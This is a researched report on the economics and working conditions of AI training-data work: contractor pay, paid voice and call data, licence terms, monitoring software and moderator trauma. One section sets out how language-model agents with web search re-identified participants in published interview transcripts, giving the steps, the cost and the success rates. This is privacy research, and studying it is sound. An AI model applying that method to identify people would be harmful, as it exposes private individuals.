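A vendor that wants to hire a civil rights attorney has to compete with her clients for her time. It can't replace her with someone who charges less, because a lab that orders legal rubrics is paying for legal judgement. But credentials raise pay only when the task calls for them. A worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that one company recruited experts in specific areas of biology, then gave them the same work as people without advanced degrees. In Egypt, 60% of respondents had a science or technical degree and still earned about a dollar an hour.

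Experts can also become less scarce as more of them sign up. They now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work, according to PYMNTS.

For work that many people can do, the rate depends more on what else they could earn nearby. Kirn Gill II, who rates Google search results for Telus in Missouri, made $14 an hour when the state's minimum wage was $13.75. He expected to lose the job when the minimum rose to $15. A label may be worth the same to the lab whether it comes from Missouri or Cairo, but the vendor only has to offer enough to attract someone in each place. One Egyptian worker claimed that tasks paying $20 in Egypt paid $450 overseas, though the surveys don't test this claim.

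### When the platform sets the price

Contributors rarely negotiate. They accept or decline the rate a platform posts, usually without knowing what the lab is paying (Mercor keeps about a third of that). Economists call an employer's ability to lower pay and still keep most of its workers monopsony power. If many platforms were competing for the same people, one that paid too little would soon have nobody left. Monopsony originally meant a market with a single buyer, but in *Monopsony Makes it Big*, Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026) argue that employers can also have this power because workers find it hard to search for other jobs or have personal reasons to prefer the one they have, such as being able to work from home.

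Suppose a vendor has ten raters at $20 an hour and must offer $21 to attract an eleventh. It then has to pay the other ten $21 as well, so the extra rater costs it $31 an hour, $21 for her and $10 for the others' raises. If her work would bring in $28 an hour, the vendor won't hire her, even though she would do it for $21, and the wage stays at $20 instead of rising to $21.

For an employer that maximises its profit, the general formula is:

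wage = marginal product × e / (1 + e)

The marginal product is what one more hour of work adds to the employer's revenue. The elasticity, *e*, measures how strongly the supply of labour responds to pay. If a 1% raise brings in 2% more labour, *e* is 2. The wage is then two thirds of the marginal product, so work worth $60 an hour pays $40. As *e* grows, the wage approaches $60.

Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2020), in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, estimated the elasticity *e* on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where some tasks take less than a minute and pay a cent. They collected a large set of task listings and used machine learning to separate the effect of pay from that of other differences between tasks. They also reanalysed five experiments in which researchers set pay at random. Both methods gave an elasticity of around 0.1, so a 10% raise attracted only about 1% more work.

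If we put 0.1 into the formula, the wage is 9% of the marginal product, so work worth $60 an hour pays $5.45. An employer that used all its power could pay this little. Some employers will pay more because they want to be fair or don't know how little they could offer. Still, pay on the site was very low. A letter from legislators, mentioned in UCLA Anderson Review, cited an estimated median of $1.77 an hour.

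Estimates for other labour markets depend heavily on the method. *Integrated analysis of informality, minimum wage, and monopsony power* (2025), a synthesis of earlier reviews, reports that one common approach gives a median elasticity of about 14, which would mean workers receive 93% of their marginal product. It also finds that researchers tend to leave out negative estimates because negative values make no sense in theory. This raises the published average and makes labour markets look more competitive than they are.

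The Mechanical Turk estimate probably fits raters better than lawyers. A lawyer with a practice knows what her next hour is worth elsewhere and can go back to her clients if a platform cuts its rate. Some evidence also suggests that skilled people do better online. In *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms?*, Stanton and Thomas (2025) studied platforms for short remote jobs, where people looking for work far outnumber the jobs. Workers still received a substantial share of the gains, and their wages were well above the lowest they would have accepted. Searching for someone else took clients effort, and workers were not perfect substitutes for one another.

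Those advantages may be weaker in AI training. A vendor that has recruited hundreds of lawyers at a single rate has little need to search for a replacement when one leaves. Qualified professionals can face monopsony too. The 2025 synthesis finds more of it among nurses and teachers, who often have few employers to choose from, and a specialist whose field interests only two or three labs could be in the same position. The large gaps in pay between platforms for similar work suggest that many people don't compare offers or can't get into the better-paying platforms. An elasticity of 0.1 is likely too low for most experts, but they may still receive less than the full value of their work.

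### The Musen pay cut

Mercor paid about 5,000 contributors $21 an hour to tag Instagram videos for a Meta project codenamed Musen. On November 11, 2025, it told them by email that the project was ending because of "project scope changes". According to Business Insider, they had recently heard that it would run until the end of the year. Soon after the email, Mercor offered them places on a similar project, Nova, at $16 an hour, which is 24% less.

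Futurism's *Short Changed* reports that the wage seemed to be the main difference between the two projects, Musen and Nova. In VnExpress' *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*, Foody, the chief executive, said the job descriptions had called Musen "temporary", and a spokeswoman called the contractors' claims "inaccurate". One contributor who moved to Nova said the tasks were nearly identical.

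A lower rate can still leave people better off if the new work is steadier. Someone who had 30 paid hours a week on Musen earned $630, and would need more than 39 hours on Nova to earn the same. Even if Nova involved no waiting, its $16 an hour would beat her old effective pay only if she had been spending more than nine unpaid hours a week waiting for Musen tasks. That is possible, since a quarter of the people in the union's survey waited more than eight hours, but the new terms would leave most contributors better off per hour only if most of them had waited that long.

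The number of people who accepted the lower rate would also be a rough test of Mercor's power over pay. If the elasticity of labor supply were 0.1, a cut from $21 to $16 would lead only about 130 of 5,000 people to leave, compared with about 2,100 if it were 2.

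## How are personal stories, voices and conversations obtained?

The contributors who tagged videos for Mercor were selling their time, but someone who sells a recording of her own phone call also sells her voice, her opinions and whatever she said on the call. Some companies buy such recordings by the minute through an app. Others pay strangers to talk to each other, and researchers pay for interviews. Companies with popular products can often collect their customers' conversations without paying.

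### Phone calls and home videos

Neon, an American app launched in September 2025, pays people to record their phone calls and sells the recordings to AI companies. It offered 30 cents a minute for calls between two Neon users and 15 cents for calls to anyone else, up to $30 a day, according to Infopackets' *App Pays Users to Record Their Voice Calls*. Neon promised users "hundreds or even thousands of dollars per year", according to the American Bazaar. At 15 cents a minute, earning $1,000 would take 111 hours of calls, or about 18 minutes a day for a year. In March 2026 the Guardian reported a payment of $200 for about 11 hours of calls, which is about 30 cents a minute, the higher advertised rate.

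*Would You Share Your Phone Calls With a Company to Make Money?* (Aiello, 2026) reports that Neon took eight days to become the second most popular free app in Apple's App Store. The company said that it recorded only the user's side of a call unless the other person also had the app. It also said that it removed personal data before selling the recordings, according to heise online's *For AI training*.

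TechCrunch's reporters then found that any logged-in user could access other people's phone numbers, the numbers they had called, and their call recordings and transcripts. These were the originals, so anything Neon had removed from the buyers' copies was still exposed. Engadget's *Call-recording app Neon goes offline after security flaw uncovered* reports that the founder, Alex Kiam, took the servers down and began telling users about the pause, but not about the flaw. Some of the transcripts also seemed to come from face-to-face conversations that users had recorded in secret, which they had a reason to do because Neon paid by the minute.

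Kiam later told Aiello that Neon had never done penetration testing, in which a company hires people to try to break into its systems. Neon brought in outside security experts, reviewed its code line by line and relaunched in early November, after about six weeks offline. Kiam said the app soon reached third place in the App Store. By the following March, Neon had $25 million in funding.

Kled AI buys photographs, videos and audio, and other apps, such as Silencio, buy ambient sound. In its contributor handbook, Kled asks for "clarity, emotion, and reality" and recommends old footage, telling contributors that "your 2015 home video still matters". Relatives who appear in such a video presumably didn't expect it to be used to train AI. According to Kled's *Trust Center*, the company's software removes bystanders' faces, while contributors agree to leave their own identifying details in. The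 same page showed 2.9 million uploads in one day, from contributors in 41 countries.

Kled has never named a buyer and promises that it never will. This hides a lab's plans from its rivals, but contributors can't find out whose models they are helping to train or ask the buyer to delete their videos. Kled announced that it had paid out over $95,000 within days of its relaunch in December 2025, but average earnings can't be worked out without knowing how many people shared that money.

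Larger companies have entered this trade using their existing workers. In March 2026 the delivery company DoorDash launched an app that pays its couriers to film household chores and record conversations in several languages. DoorDash has 8 million couriers in the United States, and Uber runs a similar programme in 30 countries, according to PYMNTS's *Your Daily Life Is Now a Data Product*.

### Paid talks between strangers

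Babel Audio, a vendor of voice data, pairs up strangers to talk. This avoids some of the problems with ordinary phone calls, which may be dull, badly recorded or full of other people's business. In *Babel Audio*, an advertisement on the freelancing site Twine, the company offered $17.50 per recorded hour for unscripted 15-minute conversations on a topic the two people choose together. In another advertisement, on Glassdoor, it offered $50 an hour for "emotionally rich" five-minute video conversations that should feel like meeting someone new.

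Vendors also buy monologues. TaskVerse's *Turn Your Conversations Into Cash* offers $8 for 10 to 12 clips of a person talking about their pet, dinner or weekend. Each clip lasts 45 to 60 seconds, and the person has to record in at least three kinds of places.

The table converts these offers to a common unit, on the assumption that Babel Audio's $50 also refers to recorded time.

| What the contributor records | Advertised pay | Pay per recorded hour |
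|---|---|---|
| Neon call to someone without the app | 15 cents a minute | $9 |
| Neon call to another user | 30 cents a minute | $18 |
| Babel Audio conversation, 15 minutes | $17.50 an hour | $17.50 |
| Babel Audio video conversation, 5 minutes | $50 an hour | $50 |
| TaskVerse clips, 7.5 to 12 minutes in all | $8 for the set | $40 to $64 |

An hour of recording can take more than an hour of work. TaskVerse estimates that its clips take 20 to 40 minutes of a contributor's time, which brings the pay down to between $12 and $24 an hour. A 15-minute Babel Audio conversation earns $4.38, or about $13 an hour if the contributor spends another five unpaid minutes meeting the partner and choosing a topic. The Neon user, by contrast, might have made the call anyway.

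People tell strangers a lot in these conversations. One Babel Audio contributor wrote in the Glassdoor review *Decent gig work for extra Income* that the conversations "can get surprisingly deep, surprisingly fast" and cover religion and politics as well as hobbies. Another reviewer's only complaint was that there wasn't enough work each week. Two anonymous reviews are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the advertisements.

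In San Francisco, companies buy similar material in person. Gazetteer SF's *Artificialize your intelligence for $25 an hour* follows a woman it calls Anne, who in 2019 earned $100 for an hour of whispering, screaming and acting sad in front of a television. She now usually gets about $25 an hour, and one company paid her $15, below the local minimum wage. For another company, she read an 800-page novel three times, first aloud, then in a whisper, then silently mouthing the words.

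Conduit, which is developing a device to turn thoughts into text, pays $25 an hour for two-hour sessions in a brain-scanning helmet. Participants chat with an AI system. It asked one woman about her regrets and a time she had given up on something, and pressed her for details when she answered vaguely. At the end of a quick briefing, just before the paperwork, a staff member mentioned that data could leak. Gazetteer SF's reporter refused to sign the nondisclosure agreement and so couldn't take part. Those who sign know roughly what data they are giving, but little about how the company will use or protect it.

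### Professional voices

A voice actor who sells a recording risks creating her own competitor. Her voice is also a biometric identifier that she can't replace as she would a stolen password. For *PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)*, Sharma, Zhou and Berisha (2025) interviewed 20 professional voice actors, with 4 to 20 years of experience, for about an hour each.

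Many of voice actors' worries begin with the audition. The actor sends a sample to a client who may be anonymous, often after signing a nondisclosure agreement that binds only the actor. Usually no written agreement limits what the client may do with the sample. One actor told the researchers that a client had used an audition recording for the job itself and booked the actor only afterwards. Some actors now treat a request for an unusually long sample as a warning, because a few minutes of clean speech can be enough to clone a voice.

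After a paid job, a client may reuse the recording for purposes outside the contract, including AI training. Actors among the 20 interviewed described cloned voices being used in erotic material and offensive political messages, and they feared fraud in their name. An actor with an agent can try to prevent this. One agent asked a television client to confirm that it wouldn't use the recording for AI. The client refused, and the actor turned down the work. Very few of the 20 had a legal representative or union protection. Sharma and colleagues note that American copyright generally protects a particular recording but not the voice itself, which weakens the position of an actor who has signed away the rights to the recording. Interviews with 20 people can't establish how often such misuse happens, but they show why an actor may have no way of finding out about it.

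Even voices that people gave for free have ended up in commercial products. LibriVox volunteers read out-of-copyright books aloud so that anyone could listen. Researchers turned many of these recordings into LibriSpeech, a dataset that helped to develop speech recognition and voice assistants. When the volunteers agreed to make audiobooks, few could have imagined voice cloning.

### What the licence allows

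Some companies now ask contributors to agree to uses that nobody has thought of yet. VocaliD, which collected recordings to make synthetic voices for people with speech impairments, told contributors that they could not withdraw their recordings and that it might use them for "other commercial purposes not yet known".

Neon's licence, as quoted by The American Bazaar, is exclusive, irrevocable, transferable, royalty-free and sublicensable through multiple tiers. If a student sells a 20-minute call for $3, "royalty-free" means that Neon and its buyers owe her nothing more, however many products they make with it. "Sublicensable through multiple tiers" means that Neon can license the call to a lab, which can license it to a contractor, and so on, without asking her. "Transferable" means that a company that buys Neon can take over the licence. "Exclusive" means that she can't sell the recording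 to anyone else, and "irrevocable" means that she can't cancel the deal, even if she offers to return the money.

Claru AI is a trading name of the AI developer Reka AI. Its *Content Submission, Likeness Release, and Indemnity Terms* let the company and its customers use a contributor's face, voice, name and biographical details forever, for any lawful purpose, including advertising and material for investors. The contributor also promises that she has consent from every identifiable person in the recording, including bystanders and "overheard voices", and that she will keep proof of it for at least seven years.

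If one of those people makes a claim, the contributor has to pay the legal costs of Claru AI and of any customer involved. Someone who films her kitchen could therefore owe legal costs if the recording picks up a neighbour's voice through the wall and the neighbour makes a claim. A court might not enforce this against an individual, and most contributors don't have enough money to make enforcement worthwhile. But the clause still helps Claru AI, which can tell its customers that someone else has taken responsibility for consent.

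Claru AI accepts no duty to delete or recall anything unless the law requires it, saying this may not be feasible once it has shared the material. Data-protection law gives people in some countries rights that a licence can't remove. The difficulty is partly real. Before training, a company can delete a recording and ask its customers to do the same. During training, each item in the dataset slightly changes a very large number of the model's parameters, and deleting a recording afterwards doesn't reverse its effects. The lab could train a new model without the recording, but it is unlikely to spend that much for one person. Researchers are developing "unlearning" methods, which adjust a finished model to weaken the influence of particular data, but it is hard to prove that nothing remains. In practice, someone who withdraws after training can usually hope only to keep her voice out of the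 next model.

Kyutai, a French research lab that collects donated voices, keeps each recording for 15 years and lets the donor withdraw consent at any time, according to its *Privacy Policy*. But under its *Terms of Use*, it may also publish the recordings in open datasets that anyone can download and reuse. If a donor then withdraws consent, Kyutai can delete its own copy but can't retrieve the copies other people have made.

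### Interviews used to simulate people

Academic researchers have shown that a buyer can offer more control than this. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults for interviews of about two hours each. An AI interviewer asked by voice for their life stories and their views on society, and chose its own follow-up questions. It also asked whether they or people close to them had ever been arrested. Participants then completed surveys, economic games and experiments, which they repeated two weeks later.

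Participants received $60 for the first session and $30 for the second, plus small bonuses from the games. At typical completion times, this is roughly $24 an hour.

The researchers wanted to know whether a language model could use these accounts to predict how each person would answer other questions. They gave the model one person's transcript, told it to imitate that person, and asked it questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour. They compared its answers with the ones the person had actually given:

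| What the model knew about the person | Answers it got right |
|---|---|
| Demographic details only | 60.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the survey answers | 72.8% |

Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 59.3%, so demographic details were almost useless. People who retook the survey after two weeks gave the same answer 79.5% of the time, so 72.8% is quite close to the best score anyone could expect. But the life stories did no better than the survey answers. Adding them to those answers gained only 3.5 percentage points and did not improve predictions of how people would behave in the economic games. For a company that wants to simulate consumers' opinions, a long questionnaire may be worth as much as a life story, and it exposes less of the person's life.

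Park and colleagues spent over six months working out the consent procedure with their university's ethics board. They warned participants that complete anonymity was hard to achieve and that future models might infer more from the same interview. Participants can ask for their data to be removed during the first 25 years. The researchers haven't released the interviews, and the data may be used only for academic research. This restriction matters commercially because three of the researchers later co-founded Simile, which sells simulations of human behaviour.

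Withdrawal can work for the main simulations because the researchers keep each interview in a separate file and insert it into the model's instructions each time they ask a question. If they delete the file, they can no longer simulate that person from her interview. They trained another model directly on participants' interviews and answers, which raised accuracy to 75.2%. Removing someone from that model would be as difficult as removing a voice from any other model.

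### Can readers trace published interviews?

Anthropic (2025) took a more open approach to interviews about work. It recruited 1,250 professionals through crowdworker platforms, including 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs. Its Claude model interviewed each for 10 to 15 minutes about how they used AI. The company published the transcripts with participants' consent, after redacting some details. Some of the material was awkward for participants, such as a fact-checker's admission of hiding AI use from colleagues.

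The day after the release, Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Anthropic that she could identify some of the scientists. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) explains that she first used a language model to find the 24 of the 125 interviews that mentioned published work. A second model with web search then looked for publications that matched each description. She checked the best matches by hand and was confident about six. Some were theses with a single author, so the match identified the speaker. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. The interviewer's follow-up questions had unintentionally made this easier by drawing out details that together pointed to one project.

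Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts and been advised to leave out identifying information if they wanted anonymity. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified the dataset's description but had taken no further action by January 8, 2026. However, its interviewer had assured people in the general workforce group that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them. A participant could reasonably have taken this as a promise of anonymity, even after agreeing to publication.

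*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) later applied Li's method to all 1,250 transcripts and found 53 that pointed to a particular person or a small group, such as the co-authors of a paper. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) used a stricter test, usually counting a match only if the model named the same person in at least three of four attempts, with high confidence in at least two. It found 43 matches, or 3.4%, and scientists were easier to identify than the general workforce. Nobody outside Anthropic can check the names against a list, so a few matches may be wrong, and the method may have missed other people.

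To get around this, Wen and Li wrote 822 artificial interviews based on public information about real people, so they knew the right answer each time. The best models named the correct person in about 48% of them. That rate doesn't apply to the general public, because these people had all introduced themselves on the internet forum Reddit and linked to pages about themselves, and many were journalists, filmmakers or company founders. The researchers also masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of the interviews that models had been able to identify. At least one model still identified the person in 85% of them. A combination of ordinary facts, such as a profession, a country and an unusual project, can identify someone without any names.

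Anthropic has since interviewed almost 81,000 people in 159 countries, and says the results "help shape how we build Claude". Its privacy policy for such studies allows it to train models on the responses and share them with selected researchers and journalists. People who take part in a research interview may therefore also contribute training data.

### Customers' conversations

A company with millions of customers has less need to recruit speakers. In 2019 Facebook was paying hundreds of contractors to transcribe recordings of its users, as Frier (2019) reported in *Facebook Stops Recording Users’ Audio, as Contract Transcriptionists Express Ethical Concerns*. The contractors heard private conversations, some of them vulgar, and Facebook didn't tell them where the audio came from. Facebook didn't pay the users it recorded.

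Chatbot makers also train on what their customers type, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. In August 2025 Anthropic asked users of its consumer plans to let it train on their chats, with the permission on by default. It is good that users have this choice, but accepting a setting in order to start chatting is weaker evidence of consent than deciding to sell a recording.

Customers sometimes pay for the service that collects their data. Luma AI, which makes image and video generators, receives an irrevocable, royalty-free and sublicensable licence to train on what its paying subscribers upload. ConductAtlas' *Input License*, a record from a service that tracks companies' terms, reports this type of provision at 262 of 352 platforms.

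Companies can learn from conversations without sharing the raw transcripts. In 2026 Anthropic let research groups at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR each study about 250,000 consumer conversations. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* reports that the researchers saw no raw transcripts or user identities. The project was for research rather than training, but it protected people better than publishing 1,250 transcripts had.

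### Crisis conversations and medical records

Consent through product terms is hardest to defend when people are in distress. Crisis Text Line, an American charity, offers free support by text message, including to people who are thinking about suicide. In January 2022 Politico reported that the charity had shared anonymised data from these conversations with Loris.ai, a for-profit company it had helped create. Loris, in which the charity had a financial stake, used the data to develop software for customer-service staff. The charity said that texters had agreed to its terms and that the data couldn't identify them. It ended the arrangement within days of the report.

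The texters had received a link to those terms, but people seeking urgent help can't be expected to study a contract, let alone refuse it. They also had no reason to expect that their messages would help companies deal with dissatisfied customers. Crisis Text Line's assurance about anonymity would need stronger evidence today, because an inexpensive model with web search can sometimes identify people from anonymized text.

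EPIC, an American privacy organisation, describes companies that pay health institutions, not patients, for "deidentified" patient records and use them to train AI. The patients may never hear of the deal.

It is unclear whether any company pays people directly for accounts of trauma or illness. Such accounts can enter a dataset even if no one advertises for them. When an interviewer asks for life stories, people will talk about bereavements and arrests, and a stranger hired for an emotionally rich conversation may talk about a diagnosis. At Babel Audio's rate, the speaker would earn $4.38 for a 15-minute conversation.

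## What are the working conditions?

People who write rubrics or label data often have less control over their time than people who sell recordings of their phone calls, who can decide when to call. The workers Dzieza interviewed included lawyers, scientists and screenwriters, and many didn't know whether they would have work the next day.

### Work that comes in batches

A former journalist, whom Dzieza calls Katya, joined Mercor when she could find little other work. She wrote prompts, ideal answers and rubrics alongside hundreds of other people. She enjoyed it, and the pay was good enough that she started saving for an apartment. Mercor paused the project two days after she began and cancelled it a few days later. Mercor sent her its next offer at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, with an onboarding call 45 minutes after she signed.

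On one project, managers announced tasks half an hour ahead, and workers dropped whatever they were doing to claim some before the tasks ran out. A screenwriter called Mimi heard for five weeks that a project was about to start. When it did, she worked in the evenings, trying to fit in as many hours as she could before bed.

Much of this follows from the way labs buy data. A lab finds that its model is weak at chemistry and orders chemistry data from a vendor. The vendor recruits chemists, who work until there is enough for a batch. They then wait while the lab tests whether the batch improves the model. The lab may then place a slightly different order, or none.

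A changed order can also put a task over the vendor's budget. Suppose the vendor quoted for four hours of work at $50 an hour, and new instructions make the task take five. The vendor can absorb the extra $50, cut the rate to $40, or tell people to finish in four hours anyway. Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed said that demands grew while time limits and pay shrank. One retail expert's target fell from eight hours a task to five, and then to three and a half.

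A senior employee of a large data company told Dzieza that labs share little information with vendors, so vendors avoid making promises to contributors. Recruiting too many people costs a vendor very little, because it doesn't pay contractors for waiting, and a surplus ensures that someone will always take the next task. The problem extends beyond Mercor. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler, in an account excerpted by Longreads, says that four platforms hired and fired her on seven projects between February and April 2026.

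### Timers and monitoring

Mercor had Katya install monitoring software before she started. Chris, who used to draft episodes of a reality TV show, worked under a program called Insightful, which recorded everything he did on his computer and timed his work to the second. If he stopped typing for a few minutes, it prompted him to say whether he had been working. Mercor could deduct time that the software classed as unproductive.

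Chris sometimes saw colleagues mention in the group chat that a tricky task had taken them longer than the target, and the next day they were gone. He began switching Insightful off while he read instructions, and if he reached the target time before he had finished, he stopped the timer and finished the task unpaid. At $50 an hour, someone who records three and a half hours for a five-hour task earns $35 for each hour worked. The false record also makes the target look realistic, so the vendor has less reason to allow more time.

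Data companies say they need this software to count hours accurately and to catch people who use AI to do the work. Labs pay these companies for human expertise, such as a lawyer's judgement, and don't want a chatbot's answers instead. The concern is justified, since the retail expert did turn to chatbots as her target shrank. But she switched Insightful off first, so the software does little to stop a determined cheat, while honest contributors have to account for every pause.

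### Removal without explanation

Surge's platform, Data Annotation, often doesn't tell people that it has dismissed them. They log in and find no tasks, which contributors call "the dash of death". This happened to a Texan with a master's degree in divinity, who had been teaching voice models to answer in a suitable tone when, for example, a user's dog had died. His support button also stopped working. He wondered whether he had worked too much or the quality of his work had slipped, but he never found out.

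A vendor may have reasons not to reveal how it detects cheating, but it could still tell a worker that the job is over, which would help them decide whether to look for other work.

### Contracts that hide the client

Contributors usually know the lab only as "the client" and the project only by a codename. If they work out which lab it is, their contracts forbid them to tell anyone, including colleagues. Some are so afraid of a breach that they make up their own names to use in place of the project codenames. One Mercor agreement lets contributors say little more than that they provided expertise in their field "to improve models for a top AI lab".

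Labs have a legitimate interest in hiding their plans from rivals. But a lawyer who has spent a year writing rubrics can't show a new employer her work, and she can't easily find out what the same work pays elsewhere. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that this secrecy is the labs' "pricing power". The secrecy also prevents people from refusing to help a particular company.

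Contributors may not know what the task is when they accept it. One lawsuit alleges that a man joined a Mercor project and only then learned that he had to record himself reading sexually explicit scripts.

Vendors can also limit what contributors say to each other. When Mercor moved people from the Musen project to the lower-paid Nova, it removed the help channels and the ability to send private messages. Thousands of people had nobody to ask whether they needed to repeat their assessments.

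### Contributors who value the work

Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, told Dzieza that projects can extend, pause or end at any time as clients' needs change. She said many complaints came from people who had expected a full-time job. In Fowler's *I Work in Hollywood* (2026), the company says that contractors "choose when and how much to work". A team leader told Fowler in a midnight message not to rely on the work or expect anything from it.

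Contributors are free to refuse work, and AWU-CWA and TechEquity also report that American data workers value flexible and accessible work. This freedom is less useful on a project where tasks disappear within minutes, because contributors have to stay available all the time to get them.

Some workers do well. Dzieza met a playwright who made $10,000 a month and a chemist who also found jobs demonstrating poker and singing for AI. Katya and Chris both liked their first projects, and a linguist had steady rubric work for a year until the models became too hard to stump. Thirty-odd interviews can't show how common each experience is, and unhappy people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But the monitoring software and confidentiality terms are company policy, so they probably affect more people than those who complained.

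### Outsourced annotation in Africa

Much of the lower-paid annotation takes place in offices run by outsourcing companies, which also operate call centres. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026) is a study of this work, carried out with people who had done it. Three of its eight authors work for a Swiss university and a data-rights organisation, PersonalData.IO, and the other five belong to the African Content Moderators Union and used to work for Sama or Majorel, two large outsourcing firms in Kenya.

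Content moderators decide whether social media posts break a platform's rules. Companies also use these decisions to train automatic filters, so moderators contribute to AI training data even when their job title doesn't mention AI.

The group met weekly for seven months from August 2024. To map the industry, union members named companies they knew from experience, and the team collected details of offices and clients from corporate websites. The team needed the members' inside knowledge because some firms change their names or advertise only "call centre services", and some people who label data have contracts as customer service representatives. The team found 17 firms, with operations across 43 of Africa's 55 countries and mostly North American and European clients. The map is more useful for locations than for numbers of workers, because it lists an impossible figure of more than three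 million employees for one firm, Africashore.

The union then sent a questionnaire through its network, and 81 people replied. Of these, 63 answered a question about problems at work, and the table shows their answers.

| Problem | Share reporting it |
|---|---|
| Low pay | 89% |
| High emotional stress | 86% |
| Fear of reprisal for speaking up | 83% |
| Sudden termination of contract | 75% |
| Lack of psychological support | 75% |
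| Absence of social and labour rights | 71% |
| Strict confidentiality agreements | 67% |

These percentages aren't representative of African data workers in general. Almost all the respondents were moderators in Kenya, most had worked for Sama, and 83% were unemployed when they replied. The union has also been pursuing legal cases against Meta, so its network probably includes many people who left on bad terms.

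Pidoux and colleagues report that data workers "do not reject the nature of their work itself" but object to the conditions. The union wants employers to recognise moderation as skilled work, with mental resilience among the skills, and pay accordingly. The paper's conclusion seems to rest mainly on the union's campaign and the weekly meetings, since the questionnaire covered employment history, contracts and problems. Moderators' work is also hard to separate from its conditions. Better pay and longer contracts would meet most of the objections in the table, but some of the emotional stress comes from the material.

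### OpenAI and Sama, 2021–2022

The best-known case of such harm in AI training began in late 2021, when OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, together worth about $200,000. Sama's employees in Kenya read and labeled passages about violence and sexual abuse to train a tool that could detect toxic text for OpenAI. Windows Central's *The human cost behind ChatGPT is worse than you think* quotes a Time magazine investigation in which one employee said a scene of bestiality in front of a child was "torture" to read. He read such passages all week and was disturbed by Friday.

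OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, of which the employees took home roughly $1.40 to $2.10, or 11% to 17%, compared with the two thirds that Mercor passes on today. Sama also had to pay for offices and other services. It said it paid employees $210 to $323 a month, more than double Kenya's minimum wage, according to BigDATAwire, and offered counselling. Employees said productivity demands made the counselling hard to use, and two said managers had refused them individual sessions.

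Sama cancelled the work in February 2022, eight months early, because it was traumatic. MobileSyrup reports that the detection tool eventually became part of ChatGPT, and that OpenAI called the labelling a "necessary step" in reducing violent and sexual content in its training data. The labelling, done by people in Kenya who read this material, is therefore part of the reason ChatGPT users see less of it.

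### How much psychological harm?

Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) can involve unwanted memories of a terrible event, constant alertness and avoidance of reminders. People can develop it from events that happened to someone else. Since 2013, the American diagnostic manual has counted repeated exposure to horrific details through a screen as a possible cause, but only if the exposure is part of the person's job.

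In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 moderators recruited in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines who worked for international contractors. The moderators reported an average of 13 unwanted memories of work material in the previous two weeks. About 26% scored above the questionnaire's threshold for probable PTSD, and 48% scored above the threshold for depression.

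These figures alone can't show that moderation made anyone ill, because they don't include scores for similar people in other jobs or for the moderators before they started. The moderators who suffered most may also have quit before the survey, which would make the job look safer than it is.

Gauthier and colleagues compared 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 data labellers and technical-support workers who didn't expect to see distressing material. The groups had similar incomes and education. Everyone filled in questionnaires and had an interview with a trained clinical assessor.

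| Measure | Moderators (19) | Comparison group (26) |
|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD, questionnaire | 26% | 15% |
| Current PTSD, interview | 5% | 0% |
| Probable depression, questionnaire | 42% | 31% |
| Current mood disorder, interview | 16% | 0% |
| Past major depression, interview | 58% | 27% |
| Hazardous drinking, questionnaire | 11% | 38% |

Five moderators scored above the PTSD threshold on the questionnaires, but the interviewers diagnosed only one. Surveys that rely on questionnaires may therefore overstate how many people have the disorder. Nearly a third of the comparison group also scored as probably depressed, and the difference in depression between the groups could easily be due to chance.

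The interviews point more clearly to harm, though the numbers are tiny. Gauthier and colleagues write that moderators were eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder, but this is based on three moderators with one and nobody in the other group. The difference was no longer significant at the follow-up three months later. The interviewers also rated moderators' PTSD symptoms as more severe, at 5.6 points out of 80 compared with almost zero for the other group. But they rated symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma. All 19 moderators had one through their work, compared with one person in the other group, so the scoring method probably accounts for part of the gap.

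The study doesn't establish cause, as its authors acknowledge, because nobody assessed the moderators before they took the job. It also provides little evidence about conditions like those at Sama, because the American moderators spent an average of less than five hours a day on distressing material and most earned at least $90,000 a year.

*Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) surveyed moderators at a single company, because anonymous online surveys may attract people who are already struggling. Of the company's roughly 200 moderators, 160 replied. About 24% had moderate to severe distress, compared with 35% in an earlier anonymous survey. Those who saw distressing material every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it less often. This supports a link between exposure and distress, but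 the study had no comparison group from another occupation. Half of the moderators who had previously worked in customer support said their wellbeing had improved since the move.

There is less evidence on how to help moderators. Spence and DeMarco found that those who used the company's wellbeing services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, but not significantly less distress overall. Moderators who worried about confidentiality were more distressed. Employers commonly offer screening, training and counselling, but the evidence review *Effectiveness of psychological interventions for remote workplace trauma* (2026) describes their effectiveness as unclear. Limits on daily exposure seem sensible, but Gauthier and colleagues couldn't test them properly because most of their participants worked a similar number of hours.

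### Which conditions do well-paid and badly paid contributors share?

Professionals are paid higher rates than earlier platform workers but have run into the same problems. Rahman and Sultana (2025), in *Digital Labor*, reviewed 143 papers from 2015 to 2024 on platform work, including small jobs on sites such as Mechanical Turk. They found that platforms suspended people without notice, gave them little chance to appeal and didn't pay for time spent waiting or learning.

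In Africa, job insecurity often comes from short contracts. In Pidoux and colleagues' survey, 15 people had contracts of less than three months, and 14 of them had worked for Sama. A Mercor contributor may have no guaranteed period of work.

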